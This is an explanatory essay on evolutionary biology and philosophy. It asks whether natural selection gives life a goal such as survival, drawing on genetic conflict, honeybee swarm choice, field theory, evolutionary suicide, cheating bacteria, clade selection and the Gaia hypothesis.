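The ancestors of today's organisms didn't always have these controls. At several points in the history of life, things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. Biologists call these changes major transitions. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* (2026) lists the origins of genomes, cells, multicellular organisms and close partnerships between species as examples. According to Ågren and Patten, enforcement and high relatedness between the parts help such wholes stay together.

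The cells of an animal's body all descend from one fertilised egg. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the animal's sperm or eggs carry copies of the same genes. The cells therefore have little evolutionary reason to compete with each other, except when a mutation makes some of them different.

Sex makes it harder to unite an organism's genes behind one goal. An organism that reproduces by copying itself passes on all its genes together, but a sexual parent passes only half of its genes to each offspring, so one allele can gain at another's expense. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* (2023) explains why fair meiosis is so important. Fair meiosis is cell division that gives the two copies of a gene an equal chance of entering a gamete. Apart from the effects of mutation and chance, an allele that can't improve its odds within the organism can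 become more common only by increasing the reproduction of its carriers.

When two cells fuse to form an offspring, their mitochondria could compete inside the new cell. The biologists Laurence Hurst and William Hamilton proposed that this is why one sex, usually the male, stopped passing on its mitochondria. In their model, a nuclear gene that destroys its own cell's mitochondria at mating can spread if it is close to a gene that makes the cell mate with the opposite type. They also found that, as their theory predicts, organisms whose cells fuse have separate sexes, whereas organisms that exchange only nuclei do not. Inheriting mitochondria from one parent prevents this competition but makes another conflict possible, because mitochondrial genes can then gain from making plants male-sterile.

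Some insect colonies have controls as well. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that would develop into males, but other workers eat many of these eggs. The queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A gene in a worker has a one in four chance of being in a son of the queen, but only a one in eight chance of being in a half-sister's son. A worker who eats other workers' eggs and raises the queen's therefore usually increases her own inclusive fitness, and she also keeps the colony working together.

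Not every kind of policing benefits a colony. Wilson describes fire ants in which workers with one version of a gene behead queens that lack it, apparently after recognising them by smell. As in honeybee policing, workers detect certain members of the colony and destroy them. But these killings help one version of the gene replace its rival, and the workers may lose a healthy queen. We can't infer that a group has a common goal just because some of its members punish others.

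The controls in bodies and colonies evolved through the same local selection that produced the conflicts. A gene that suppresses a driver spreads if it leaves more copies than its alternatives, just as the driver does. Enforcement can therefore evolve without a designer, but only where it helps the genes responsible for it spread.

### How much conflict can an agent contain?

Wilson objects that Okasha's condition of unity is unclear. If even one trait that evolved for some other reason destroyed an organism's unity, hardly any organism would count as an agent, because conflicts between genes are so common. Okasha accepts minor disunity, but Wilson thinks this makes the condition much less useful for deciding when to stop calling something an agent. People often have conflicting desires, and we stop treating them as agents only in extreme cases.

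Wilson adds that we could describe even a male-sterile plant as an agent by attributing a richer psychology to it. We might say that it lets its mitochondrial genes stop it from making pollen, or that it has decided on the whole to put up with them. Someone who believes that evolution has a single goal could likewise say that evolution tolerates the conflict between foxes and rabbits.

Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, so a few conflicts wouldn't prove that evolution has no goal. But his description of the plant would fit anything the plant did, because we could always say that the plant had decided to allow it. To call a conflict a tolerated exception, we need some evidence of the goal it departs from. We have that evidence for a plant, because its roots, leaves and most of its genes contribute to its reproduction, and a nuclear gene that restored its pollen could spread. Foxes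 and rabbits have no comparable set of shared adaptations for their conflict to interrupt.

The same standard explains why some groups can count as agents. According to Birch's review of Okasha's book, Okasha accepts a group as an agent only if it suppresses selection among its members enough to show unity of purpose. Multicellular organisms, which are groups of cells, meet this condition. The most advanced insect societies may meet it too, but most groups of animals don't.

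### Does anything unite a species, or all of life?

Members of a species have more in common than a fox and a rabbit do, since they exchange genes. But that doesn't make selection favour whatever is best for the species. *Evolving to Extinction* shows this with the ratio of daughters to sons. Suppose every mother in a population has three daughters and one son, and one male can mate with several females. This population has 50% more grandchildren per mother than one in which mothers have two of each, so it grows faster.

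However, every child has one father and one mother, so when there are three females for each male, males average three times as many offspring as females, or twelve each if each female has four. A mother with three daughters and a son then has 24 grandchildren, while a mother with four sons has 48. Selection therefore favours mothers who have more sons, and nothing preserves the ratio at which the population would grow fastest. The advantage of having more sons disappears when males and females are equally common, provided sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

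An allele that made its carrier die to save the whole species would do even worse. It would save organisms with and without the allele, but only carriers would die, so the allele would become less common. If the species needed such sacrifices regularly, it could lose the allele and then die out.

Species split and go extinct, so those with better controls on conflict might last longer or produce more new species. But this process is usually slower than selection within a species. The driver in the numerical example took only fourteen generations to replace almost all of its rivals. Extinction can eliminate a harmful driver along with its species, but it doesn't stop the driver while the species is still alive.

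Enforcement can also unite different species. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they now reproduce only inside host cells. The nucleus and the mitochondria still have some conflicts, but neither can reproduce for long without the other. Most species don't depend on each other in this way. Rabbits would be safer if foxes hunted less, but a rabbit allele can't switch off a fox's genes the way a suppressor can switch off a driver in the same cell. It can spread by making rabbits faster or harder to find, which may leave foxes with less food.

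Life as a whole is even less like an organism. A good suppressor spreads among flies because those that have it can leave more offspring than those that don't. Life on Earth as a whole has no offspring and doesn't compete with other living worlds, so that kind of selection couldn't have given it the controls that unite an organism's cells and genes.

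## Can a process with no centre still have a goal?

Nothing forces all the parts of evolution towards one outcome. People who believe evolution has a goal can fairly reply that many things pursue goals with nobody in charge. No ant runs an ant colony, no single cell directs the growth of an embryo, and no single neuron makes a brain's decisions. If these can have goals, evolution could have one too, even though it consists of local changes.

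Flatworms show how widely control can be spread. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes experiments by the biologist Michael Levin on worms that had lost both head and tail. When an experimenter changes the electrical state of the remaining piece, it can grow a head at each end. After later cuts it grows two heads again, although its genes have not changed. The form the worm returns to seems to depend on an electrical pattern across its whole body, which no single cell contains.

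So the critics can't rely on evolution's lack of a centre. They have to show that these systems contain something evolution lacks. Honeybees are a good place to look for it, because biologists can watch signals pass from bee to bee.

### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and gather in a cluster nearby. A few hundred of the oldest fly off to scout for a new nest site. A scout that finds a suitable hole returns and performs a waggle dance, a series of short runs whose angle indicates the direction of the site.

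Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose. On an island off Maine with almost no trees, and therefore few natural nest sites, they offered each of five swarms five nest boxes. One box held 40 litres, a size that bees like, and the other four held 15 litres, which bees accept if they find nothing better. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. If swarms chose at random, the chance of exactly four doing so would be 0.64%. In two of the successful trials, the scouts found the large box about four hours after they had found a small one, so those swarms didn't simply take the first acceptable site. In the trial that failed, the scouts hardly danced for the large box, and the researchers don't know why.

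This method works without any bee comparing the five boxes. Scouts dance longer and faster for a better site. In one swarm that had a choice of two boxes, dances for the 40-litre box averaged 37.5 waggle runs, and dances for the 15-litre box averaged 14.2. The researchers recorded 43 dances for the larger box and 13 for the smaller one, which makes about 1,610 runs against 185. Earlier experiments suggest that bees pick a dance to follow at random, in which case about nine recruits in ten would go to the larger box. Some of these recruits then dance for it too. Each scout gradually loses interest in her site, so a site that attracts few recruits never builds up a crowd. When enough scouts support one site, they make a piping sound, and the other bees warm up for flight.

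Two equally good sites could still leave a swarm stuck. Seeley et al. (2011) gave swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts from one box pink and those from the other yellow. Scouts sometimes butt a dancer with their heads while giving a short buzz, and a dancer that gets enough of these "stop signals" quits dancing. While the swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. In the researchers' mathematical model, the scouts stay evenly divided if stop signals are rare, but if the signals are common enough, any small lead grows until the whole swarm agrees. In similar models of decision-making in primate brains, groups of neurons gather evidence for one option and inhibit the groups that favour another.

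Seeley and Buhrman also changed the boxes while swarms were choosing. At 12:30 one day, when a swarm clearly preferred a 40-litre box, they enlarged its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres, a size bees dislike. The scouts abandoned it, more gathered at the 15-litre box, and at 13:28 the swarm flew off towards it. Two other swarms also switched to the smaller box after the same change. A swarm therefore seeks the best home available, judged by the bees' own preferences, and isn't committed to a particular place. When they published, Seeley and Buhrman didn't know whether colonies in larger boxes do better.

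The swarm shows that a system can have a goal without a centre. But it has scouts that detect when the options change, and signals that alter what other bees do. Its members also have largely the same interests, and natural selection between colonies can explain how they came to follow useful rules. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the philosopher James DiFrisco similarly describes the goal-directedness of organisms as "something that evolved by natural selection". To compare evolution with a swarm, we need to find something in evolution that has the same function as the dances and stop signals.

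### Guidance from outside

McShea's answer is that the guidance comes from outside. A sea turtle returns to breed on the beach where it hatched, and the Earth's magnetic field guides it there. If a current drags the turtle off course, the field is there too, and the turtle can correct its path. The turtle needs a complicated brain to use the field, but without the field its brain would have no information about where the beach is. McShea builds a general theory, called field theory, on cases like this. Applied to evolution, it has four steps:

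1. Goal-directed things return to their path after a disturbance and can find it from many starting points.
2. They can do this because they are inside a field, a larger physical structure that influences them wherever they go and that changes slowly compared with them.
3. A lineage is inside such a structure, its ecology, which includes the climate, food, predators and everything else that affects which traits are useful.
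4. A lineage that changes by natural selection is therefore goal-directed to some degree, much as a bacterium is when it swims towards a higher concentration of food.

McShea offers the second step as a claim about how known goal-directed systems work, not as a definition. It avoids the old worry that a future goal would have to cause present events, because the field that guides the system already exists.

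McShea's main biological example is a bird on Aldabra, a coral atoll in the Seychelles. The white-throated rail of Madagascar can fly, but the rails on Aldabra can't. Hume and Martill, in *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, compared the modern birds with three fossil bones. Two are wing bones at least about 127,000 years old, almost identical to those of the flightless birds alive today. The sea later covered the whole atoll and killed all its land animals. The third, a leg bone from about 100,000 years ago, after the atoll had re-emerged, also has features typical of a flightless bird. Flying rails must therefore have settled on Aldabra again, most likely from Madagascar, and their descendants also lost the ability to fly.

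Both times, Aldabra had no predators on the ground, so flight was of little use. Flight muscles take a lot of energy to maintain, and a flying bird risked being blown out to sea. McShea treats the second loss of flight as evidence that a lineage can reach the same outcome from different starting points. He adds that random variation must often have pushed the birds off the path to flightlessness and that selection brought them back.

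The fossils give only limited support to this. Both populations descended from the same species, so their starting points differed in little except time. Three bones also can't show how often the wings grew larger and then shrank again. Other islands provide better evidence. According to the University of Kent's *New research into flightlessness in the Aldabra rail* (2020), many island birds have lost flight independently, and rails have done so especially often.

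McShea doesn't claim that anything intended these outcomes or that they were inevitable. A turtle can die on the way to its beach, and a trend can stop before reaching its goal. The goals can also be vague. An ecology that favours intelligence might lead to an octopus's intelligence or an ant's. McShea accepts the complaint that field theory only restates natural selection. He intends the restatement to show what a lineage has in common with a turtle or a bacterium, so it doesn't help biologists predict anything new about rails.

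### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl also meets McShea's conditions, just as the marble passed Nagel's original test. Nagel wanted to exclude systems like this, which simply follow natural laws. McShea replies that everything follows natural laws, including Nagel's example of a goal-directed device, the governor that controls an engine's speed. McShea and Babcock therefore accept that the ball is goal-directed, though only "minimally", because it is so simple.

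This is a consistent position, but it makes the claim about evolution much weaker. If a ball in a bowl is slightly goal-directed, we need to know how much more goal-directed evolution is. McShea suggests measuring, for example, how reliably a system returns to its path and how specific its target is, but leaves measuring evolutionary trends to later work.

Okasha doubts that goal-directed things form a natural kind, a group whose members share something important besides the label. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its home stream, but we can't learn how one of these works by studying the others. From a young age, people also tend to see purposes where there are none. Okasha suggests that these processes may have nothing in common except that they all remind us of someone pursuing a goal.

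Field theory suggests that goal-directed systems might have an outside guide in common, and this idea can be useful in research. Dung beetles roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal them. When researchers fitted the beetles with head shields that hid the night sky, the beetles became disoriented, because they had been steering by the Milky Way. Babcock and McShea recommend looking for an outside guide like this whenever an animal seems to be pursuing a goal.

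However, they count very different things as fields, from the Milky Way to advertising. One of their examples is a mass of mosquitoes in Alaska, which drives caribou towards places with fewer insects. They answer that "field" is no vaguer than "mechanism", which scientists use all the time. That may be true, but a clock and a kidney both contain mechanisms, and nobody concludes that they have similar purposes. Likewise, even if a lineage and a bacterium are both inside fields, that is no reason to think the lineage has the bacterium's other abilities.

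### Is there one field for all of life?

If we accept field theory, evolution has a great many goals, and they change when the surroundings do. The ecology of Aldabra guided rails towards flightlessness, while their relatives on Madagascar kept the ability to fly. Flightlessness also made the island birds more likely to die out. According to the University of Kent, the loss of flight has contributed to the high extinction rate of island birds over the last 50,000 years. Hume and Martill describe the Aldabra rail as the last flightless bird in the Indian Ocean. A flightless relative on Réunion survived until at least the end of the 17th century, and another on Assumption Island, which could fly poorly or not at all, died out between 1907 and 1937. The flying rails of Madagascar are still there.

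Some fields may also be too unstable for the theory. McShea requires a field to change more slowly than whatever it guides, and claims that it does so wherever selection occurs. This does seem true of Aldabra, which stayed free of predators while its rails lost the ability to fly. But a fox's ecology includes rabbits, which evolve as well. In the cycle of toxin-making bacteria, each change in the population changes the conditions that guide it, so it is hard to see what stable structure could be directing it.

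A single goal for all of life would need a field that covers the whole planet. McShea suggests that the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, which began about 2.5 billion years ago, was such a field. Over more than 500 million years, it moved most lineages towards tolerating or breathing oxygen. This is probably the best example of a goal that much of life shared. But that goal concerned one kind of trait during one part of life's history, and some microbes still live where there is no oxygen.

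The other suggestion is the flow of energy from the sun to the Earth and back into space. Some theorists compare the history of life to the development of a hurricane, which depends on the temperature difference between the sea and the upper atmosphere. McShea calls this idea speculative. He doubts that a flow of heat could by itself direct anything as complicated as an embryo, and thinks it would need many smaller fields, one inside another, to direct the details. Gravity similarly pulls every river downhill, but they don't all reach the same sea. Even if the idea is right, the result would be larger and more complex ecosystems, which is a different goal from survival.

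Field theory also rules out some trends that seem to apply to all of life. McShea rejects those that follow from logic or mathematics alone. For example, variation among a group of identical animals can only stay the same or increase, because it starts at zero. But suppose that the first birds were about as small as a bird can be. As they split into more species, their average size would tend to rise, because they had more room to get larger than smaller. McShea accepts this trend as goal-directed if very small birds really do survive less well, because their ecology then acts as a barrier.

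This rule is a problem for people who think the goal is survival. "What lasts is what lasts" is true without a field to make it true, so by McShea's standard it doesn't describe a goal.

### Disturb the goal and see what responds

We can compare evolution with the swarm by pushing the quantity that is supposed to be the goal away from its usual value and seeing whether it returns. If it does, we also need to check whether whatever brought it back was responding to the disturbance, since it could have returned by luck. The swarms pass this test. When the researchers made the chosen home worse, the scouts detected the change and danced less, and the swarm moved to a better one.

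Evolution passes the test for some quantities. One is the ratio of females to males. Selection favours mothers who have more sons only while males are scarce, so the population returns to a balanced ratio with no one in charge. Another is probably the wing size of the Aldabra rail. If someone released rails with slightly larger wings on the atoll, selection should make the wings smaller again, provided there were still no predators.

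The survival of a lineage is different. Take the earlier population of 1,000 organisms in which a tenth carry a variant with 1.1 offspring each and the others have 1.0. After ten generations, there are about 1,159 organisms, and the variant's share is 22%. Now suppose that a disaster halves everyone's offspring, to 0.55 and 0.5. Dividing both fitnesses by two makes no difference to the equation for the variant's share, because the twos cancel:

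p′ = 0.55p / (0.55p + 0.5(1 − p)) = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1.0(1 − p))

The variant's expected share after ten generations is therefore still 22%, but only about one organism is left. Selection has acted just as it would have in a healthy population. Nothing in this equation changes when a whole population is about to die out, so selection does not respond to that danger as the scouts did when their future home got worse.

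Resistant cells spread among Ayala's bacteria because selection acted on the difference between them and the ordinary cells, not on the drop in numbers. A weaker dose that slowed the ordinary cells without shrinking the population would also let resistant cells take over, as long as they divided faster. The population recovered within hours of the antibiotic because the successful type happened to be one that could live with the drug, so the recovery isn't a counterexample. Selection acts on differences in the same way when a driving chromosome spreads through a population of flies, and that population can die out as a result.

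Populations also recover for reasons other than selection. After a hard winter, the surviving rabbits have more grass each and raise more young, which would happen even if they were all genetically identical. A rabbit population can therefore pass the test for its own size, within limits. But this feedback acts on one species in one place, and more rabbits may mean less food for nearby hares.

The test is so easy that the ball in the bowl passes it, so passing is weak evidence of anything like intelligence. Failing such an easy test, however, is a serious problem for the idea that survival is evolution's goal. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) proposes the harder test of whether a system gives up short-term gains for larger ones later. Swarms arguably do this when their scouts recruit slowly to a mediocre box and keep searching for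 hours. Natural selection alone can't, because it favours whichever type reproduces fastest at the time. That is why Wright needed chance to carry populations across the valleys between his peaks.

Field theorists distinguish having a goal from being an agent. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) argue that a thing is more of an agent the more layers of guiding fields it has inside it. A swarm's dances and stop signals are inside the swarm. But the rails lost their wings because of conditions on the atoll, and the lineage had no comparable internal signals to direct its members.

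The number of species on Earth is a more promising quantity for life as a whole. McShea notes that it has risen quickly after mass extinctions, the largest disturbances in the record. Extinctions leave habitats empty, and surviving lineages can spread into them and split into new species, so the recovery could be a real response to the loss. He warns that chance is hard to rule out, partly because nobody has settled how fast or how similar the recoveries would have to be. Even a reliable recovery would restore the variety of life without bringing back the lineages that died out.

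## Has selection kept life going for billions of years?

Most lineages have ended, but every organism alive today has an unbroken line of ancestors going back more than three billion years. We would see the same record whether something had worked to keep life going or life had simply been lucky, so the record doesn't show that survival is evolution's goal, though it may look like the best evidence for it.

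### What survivors see

Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and on each of them life has an even chance of dying out every billion years. About 500 of the planets still have life after one billion years, 250 after two, 125 after three and 62 after four, though nothing protected life on any of them. Intelligent beings can evolve only on a planet where life has lasted, so any who appear after four billion years will find an unbroken history of life behind them. Beings on a planet where something did protect life would find the same history.

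This is anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that observers exist. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) consider it a useful null model, an explanation to rule out before accepting a more ambitious one.

How well luck explains life's survival depends on the odds. If life has an even chance of lasting each billion years, it lasts four billion on one planet in sixteen. If the chance is one in a thousand, it lasts that long on one planet in a trillion. The Milky Way has roughly a trillion stars, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* by the computer scientist Rudy Arthur (2026). If life had started around every one of them, our galaxy might still have one planet where it lasted four billion years. Nobody can work out the real odds from the Earth's history alone, because observers always look back on a past without a fatal disaster, whether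 their planet is safe or dangerous.

### Adaptation that leads to extinction

The great majority of species that ever lived have died out, as *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) notes. We might expect otherwise if selection worked to make lineages last. People usually explain these extinctions by environmental changes the species couldn't adapt to, which would show only that selection sometimes fails. Evolutionary suicide, in which a population dies out because it adapted, is a bigger problem for the idea that selection aims at survival.

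In some models, adaptation goes beyond lowering mean fitness and destroys the whole population. The animals in Gardner's selfish population were worse off than before, but they still had two offspring each. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, study the earliest model of such extinction, which Matsuda and Abrams published in 1994.

In this model, prey that spend more effort looking for food have more young but also meet more predators. If predators are dangerous enough, selection favours prey that forage less. A predator that has caught something can't hunt for a while. As the prey become harder to catch, more of the predators are searching at any moment, so foraging becomes more dangerous for each prey animal. Selection then favours even less foraging, and the population shrinks because its members have fewer young.

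Let c be the foraging effort and n the number of prey in thousands. With the values that Vitale and Kisdi use for the prey in several examples, and a predator density of 0.5, the population's growth rate per head is

c/(1 + c) − 0.1 − 0.25n − 0.5c/(1 + cn)

The first term is births, and the others are deaths from causes unrelated to crowding, from crowding and from predators. The population settles at about 1,850 animals if the foraging effort is 4, and at about 1,520 if it is 3. In a population with an effort of 3, a mutant with an effort of 2.9 has a birth rate 0.0064 lower than the others, but its death rate from predators is 0.0090 lower, so it spreads. At an effort of 2.5, there are about 1,230 animals. Selection still favours less foraging, but once the effort falls below about 2.33, deaths outnumber births at every population size and the prey die out.

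Just before that point, the population still has nearly 1,000 animals. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg points out that evolutionary suicide always starts from a fairly high population density, unlike the extinction of a species that gradually becomes rarer. So a population that looks healthy can collapse after one more small adaptation.

The result depends on the predators having something else to eat. Matsuda and Abrams found that evolutionary suicide could not occur if the predators lived only on this prey, so that their numbers depended on how much of it they caught. Vitale and Kisdi also added a second prey species to the model. In some cases, the evolution of the first species allowed the second to move in, which made the first species' evolutionary suicide possible.

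Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) explain in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* that earlier models of self-extinction used frequency-dependent selection, under which what is good for an individual can differ from what is good for its population. Researchers can observe the same conflict in bacteria.

### Cheating bacteria

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains that only a small minority of these cells become spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. The cells have to exchange chemical signals to build a fruiting body. Some mutants, which biologists call cheaters, make too little signal and produce few or no spores on their own, but in a mixed group they use other cells' signals and form more than their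 share of the spores.

Fiegna and Velicer tested what happens when cheaters and cooperators live together for several generations of spores. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a summary of the experiment, they mixed each of three genetically different cheater strains with cooperators, starting with 1% cheaters. The mixtures then went through five cycles, each with growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation on a plate.

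Some cheaters and cooperators could coexist for a long time, because their relative success depended on how common each was. In other cases, cheating caused the population to crash, which could eliminate the cheaters while cooperators survived. One cheater mutated into a new kind of cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. Phoenix replaced the original cooperators, and the cheater strain it came from couldn't exploit it.

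The experiment therefore supports both sides to some extent. Selection favoured cheaters even when their spread was about to ruin the population, but it also favoured Phoenix, a cooperator that could resist them. Phoenix spread because it did better than its competitors, not because the population was in danger.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, observed a more complete collapse in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They fed it gelatin, which the cells can use only after enzymes outside them have broken it down. Cooperators make these enzymes, while cheaters save resources by not making them and benefit from their neighbours' enzymes. The bacteria lived in a 100-millilitre chemostat, a vessel where fresh food constantly flows in and liquid and cells flow out at the same rate, in this case 12 millilitres an hour. In two runs of about eight days,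 cooperators alone maintained a dense population. The researchers also ran four cultures that contained cheaters, and found that introducing cheaters made populations collapse completely.

A mathematical model in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* shows why a very small number of cheaters can be enough to wipe out a population. The ratio of cooperators to cheaters always falls, because cheaters get the same food without using any of it to make the enzymes. Eventually there are too few cooperators to feed the population, and both types die out.

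The outflow is important because in a closed flask, cheaters might stop the population from growing, but nothing would wash away the remaining cells. The cultures were also well mixed, so cheaters could always reach the enzymes. Lynn and colleagues list several ways cooperating microbes can avoid collapse, such as poisoning cheaters or keeping some of the benefits for themselves. Populations without such defences should be more likely to die out, so the defences should be more common among the survivors than they were at the start. This kind of sorting is the basis of the best argument that selection has helped life to last.

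### Can selection work on one planet?

In the 1970s, the scientists James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis argued that life helps keep the Earth habitable, for example by regulating the atmosphere. They called this the Gaia hypothesis. Arthur and Wilkinson define Gaia as the system formed by all living things and the non-living processes they interact with. If the hypothesis is right, life has lasted partly because this system has helped keep the Earth habitable.

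The biologist Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 that natural selection couldn't have produced such a system. Selection needs a population whose members reproduce, but there is only one Gaia, and it has no offspring. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle made similar criticisms around the same time. But over the next forty years he became much more sympathetic to Gaia, and he now argues that survival without reproduction can also be a form of selection.

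Selection by survival sorts things by how long they last. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 planets have a natural system that gives life a 90% chance of surviving each billion years, while on the other 900 the chance is still 50%. After four billion years, life remains on about 66 of the protected planets and 56 of the others. The protected share of planets with life has risen from 10% to 54%, although no planet has reproduced. Beings on a planet where life has lasted that long therefore have some reason to suspect that it has a protective system.

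This answers part of Dawkins's objection, but it relies on a population of living planets that nobody has observed. Sequential selection avoids this problem because it involves only one planet, which passes through different states over time. Suppose that life and its environment can be in either of two states. In any 100 million years, the unstable state has a 50% chance of breaking down and the stable state has a 5% chance. After each breakdown, the planet is equally likely to enter either state. The unstable state lasts 200 million years on average and the stable state lasts two billion, so in the long run the planet spends about 91% of its time in the stable state.

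The example assumes that some life survives every breakdown. If a breakdown sometimes kills everything, the planet can enter a third state, lifelessness, which may last longer than either of the others. Sequential selection would then favour a dead planet, because it sorts states only by how long they last. Any bias towards life must therefore have another cause.

### Clades and a tank of bacteria

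In *Making the most of clade selection* (2016), Doolittle also applies selection by survival to clades, an argument that doesn't require other planets or other states of this one. A clade is an ancestral species together with all its descendants, such as the mammals. A clade can't have offspring, because any species that descends from it is still part of it. It can only grow, shrink or die out. Doolittle argues that some clades last longer than others because of features of the clade as a whole, and that this is a form of selection.

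A clade might last longer if it has many species, if those species live in different ways, if it is spread over a wide area and, possibly, if its species help one another. Suppose a disaster gives every species a 90% chance of extinction. A clade with one species has a 10% chance of surviving. If a clade has 20 species that live differently enough for their fates to be independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if all 20 depend on the same habitat and live or die together, the clade's chance is still 10%.

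Fossils support the idea that variety matters. Neto and Doolittle (2022), in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, cite a study by Knope and colleagues of 30,074 living and 19,992 fossil genera of marine animals. Clades whose members lived in different ways were better protected against extinction, while mass extinctions mainly hit clades with many genera that lived in similar ways. The palaeontologist David Jablonski had earlier found that having many species helped clades of clams and snails survive in ordinary times, but not in the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. In that extinction, clades that were spread over a wide area survived better, regardless of how widely each of their species was spread.

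Neto and Doolittle use an imaginary chemostat to explain how such selection could work. It holds a billion cells in one litre, all descended asexually from a single bacterium. The outflow removes cells at random as fast as the others replace them. By the time every cell has divided once, about a quarter of the original cells have two descendants left in the tank, half have one and a quarter have none. Each original cell and its descendants form a subclone, which corresponds to a clade. Subclones keep disappearing until every cell in the tank descends from one of the original billion.

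A subclone can improve its chances by growing faster. It can also last longer if some of its cells tend to stick to the walls, where the outflow doesn't remove them. Cells from the walls then keep moving back into the liquid, so the subclone may outlast one that grows faster. A high mutation rate might also help, because although most mutations would be harmful, an occasional useful one could save the subclone from extinction. Its cells might also cooperate, for instance by supplying nutrients that other cells can no longer make.

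Okasha argued that clade selection is redundant, because a clade grows only when its species split, and selection between species can explain that. Doolittle answers that having many species is a different feature from whatever caused them to multiply. Neto and Doolittle add that many different mutations could make a subclone grow faster, so an explanation based on its growth doesn't depend on which one occurred. They compare this with explaining the First World War by Europe's system of alliances instead of by the accuracy of the assassin Gavrilo Princip. This defends such explanations well, but still nothing makes a clade's members serve its survival. Doolittle himself notes that a beetle species doesn't need the other 380,000 or so species of beetle.

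The chemostat also shows how selection at one level can work against survival at another. Neto and Doolittle imagine cells that gain an advantage by bursting other cells and eating the contents. These cells might take over the tank and then die out when nothing was left to eat. With many separate tanks, the populations without such cells would last longer.

Doolittle describes life as "the last clade standing". All living things descend from a common ancestor, which probably shared the early Earth with other cells whose descendants have all died out. Selection may have favoured our ancestor's clade over its rivals, but Doolittle's own model shows that chance would eventually leave a single clade even if all had the same prospects. Our common ancestry therefore isn't evidence that selection was responsible for our clade's survival.

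### Can a filter build anything?

Critics accept that some things last longer than others but doubt that this can explain complex adaptations. Dawkins compares the process to waves sorting pebbles by size on a beach. He calls it "one-off selection" because no stage builds on an earlier one. Okasha similarly writes that selection on entities that don't reproduce "is not very interesting, and will not lead to adaptation". Each round of sorting leaves fewer things to sort and adds nothing new.

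Doolittle replies that a clade differs from a beach because its species continue to evolve. A new feature can spread in one part of a surviving clade, and another can then arise among the species that have it. Doolittle also quotes an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, in which a lineage that happens to be slightly more widespread than its rivals survives a disaster and moves into the places they have left. It is now even more widespread, so it is more likely to survive the next disaster.

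A harder objection, which Doolittle also discusses, is that clade selection only puts a "rubber stamp" on what selection has produced at lower levels. Suppose instead that all 1,000 planets start without protection, but that at the beginning of each billion years, every unprotected planet with life has a 10% chance of gaining a safeguard that raises its chance of survival from 50% to 90%. After four billion years, life remains on about 164 planets, and 75% of these have the safeguard. If no planet had lost its life, only 34% would have it. The objection is right that selection by survival didn't produce any of the safeguards, but it more than doubled the share of planets with life that have one.

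Something else must therefore explain where the safeguards come from. One of Doolittle's examples is gene exchange between bacteria, which gives them access to a large common stock of genes and may have helped them last for billions of years. But the pieces of DNA that move between cells may have spread because moving helped them copy themselves, like the plasmids in Berglas's example. If so, the benefit to bacteria as a whole explains why gene exchange is still around, but not why it arose.

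Arthur thinks persistence can do more than this, even in a population of one. His argument begins with a combination lock that has letters on its wheels. If the lock has four wheels and we try one random combination every second, we need about 457,000 seconds (more than five days) on average to find the right word. If each correct letter stays in place, we need at most 104 seconds on average, even if we have to find the letters in order. For a lock with 23 letters, Arthur gives about 10²⁵ years for the first method and about ten minutes for the second. The second method works with a single lock that never reproduces.

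The same arithmetic counts against the idea that Gaia arose by luck. A trillion random guesses, one for each of a trillion planets, would probably include a given eight-letter word but probably not a given nine-letter one. Arthur concludes that even a very large number of planets can't explain a complex system of regulation that appears all at once. But luck could still explain life's survival. Ordinary natural selection could have built the parts of such a system one at a time, for reasons unrelated to the planet's future, and the parts could then have happened to work well together. Life also may not have needed a complex system to last.

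Arthur gives three conditions for what he calls cumulative selection. A thing's features must vary randomly, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must be slow enough for earlier gains to remain. A population evolving by natural selection can meet these conditions, but so can Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspen stems in Utah that covers about 40 hectares. New stems come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, so when a stem comes up in good soil, its successors are likely to be in good soil too. The grove gradually becomes denser where conditions are better, although it never reproduces as a whole. If new stems could appear anywhere, the grove would keep losing these gains.

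By this standard, selection by survival in its simplest form is only a sieve, because the things it sorts don't change. Clades can qualify, since the number and variety of their species change over time. Arthur thinks Gaia also qualifies, and uses a model called Daisyworld to explain why. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their planet, while white daisies reflect sunlight and cool it. When the planet is too hot, more black daisies make it harder for daisies to grow, and more white ones make it easier. The mixture therefore shifts until the temperature is close to the best one for both.

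Doolittle complains that regulation is "baked in" to Daisyworld. Arthur and Wilkinson reply that he overlooks decades of later models. In one by Williams and Lenton, microbes in flasks follow simple rules for reproduction and mutation, and nutrient recycling emerges without being one of the rules. Arthur and Wilkinson support the Gaia hypothesis and agree that persistence is important, but they see no need to stretch natural selection to cover it. They think Gaia has to be consistent with natural selection, as it does with physics, without being a product of selection. They also criticise Doolittle for saying little about the environment, which is half of Gaia.

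If they are right, the Earth could have regulated itself for billions of years without any selection for long survival. The models show that this is possible, but they can't show how much of life's actual survival was due to regulation and how much to luck.

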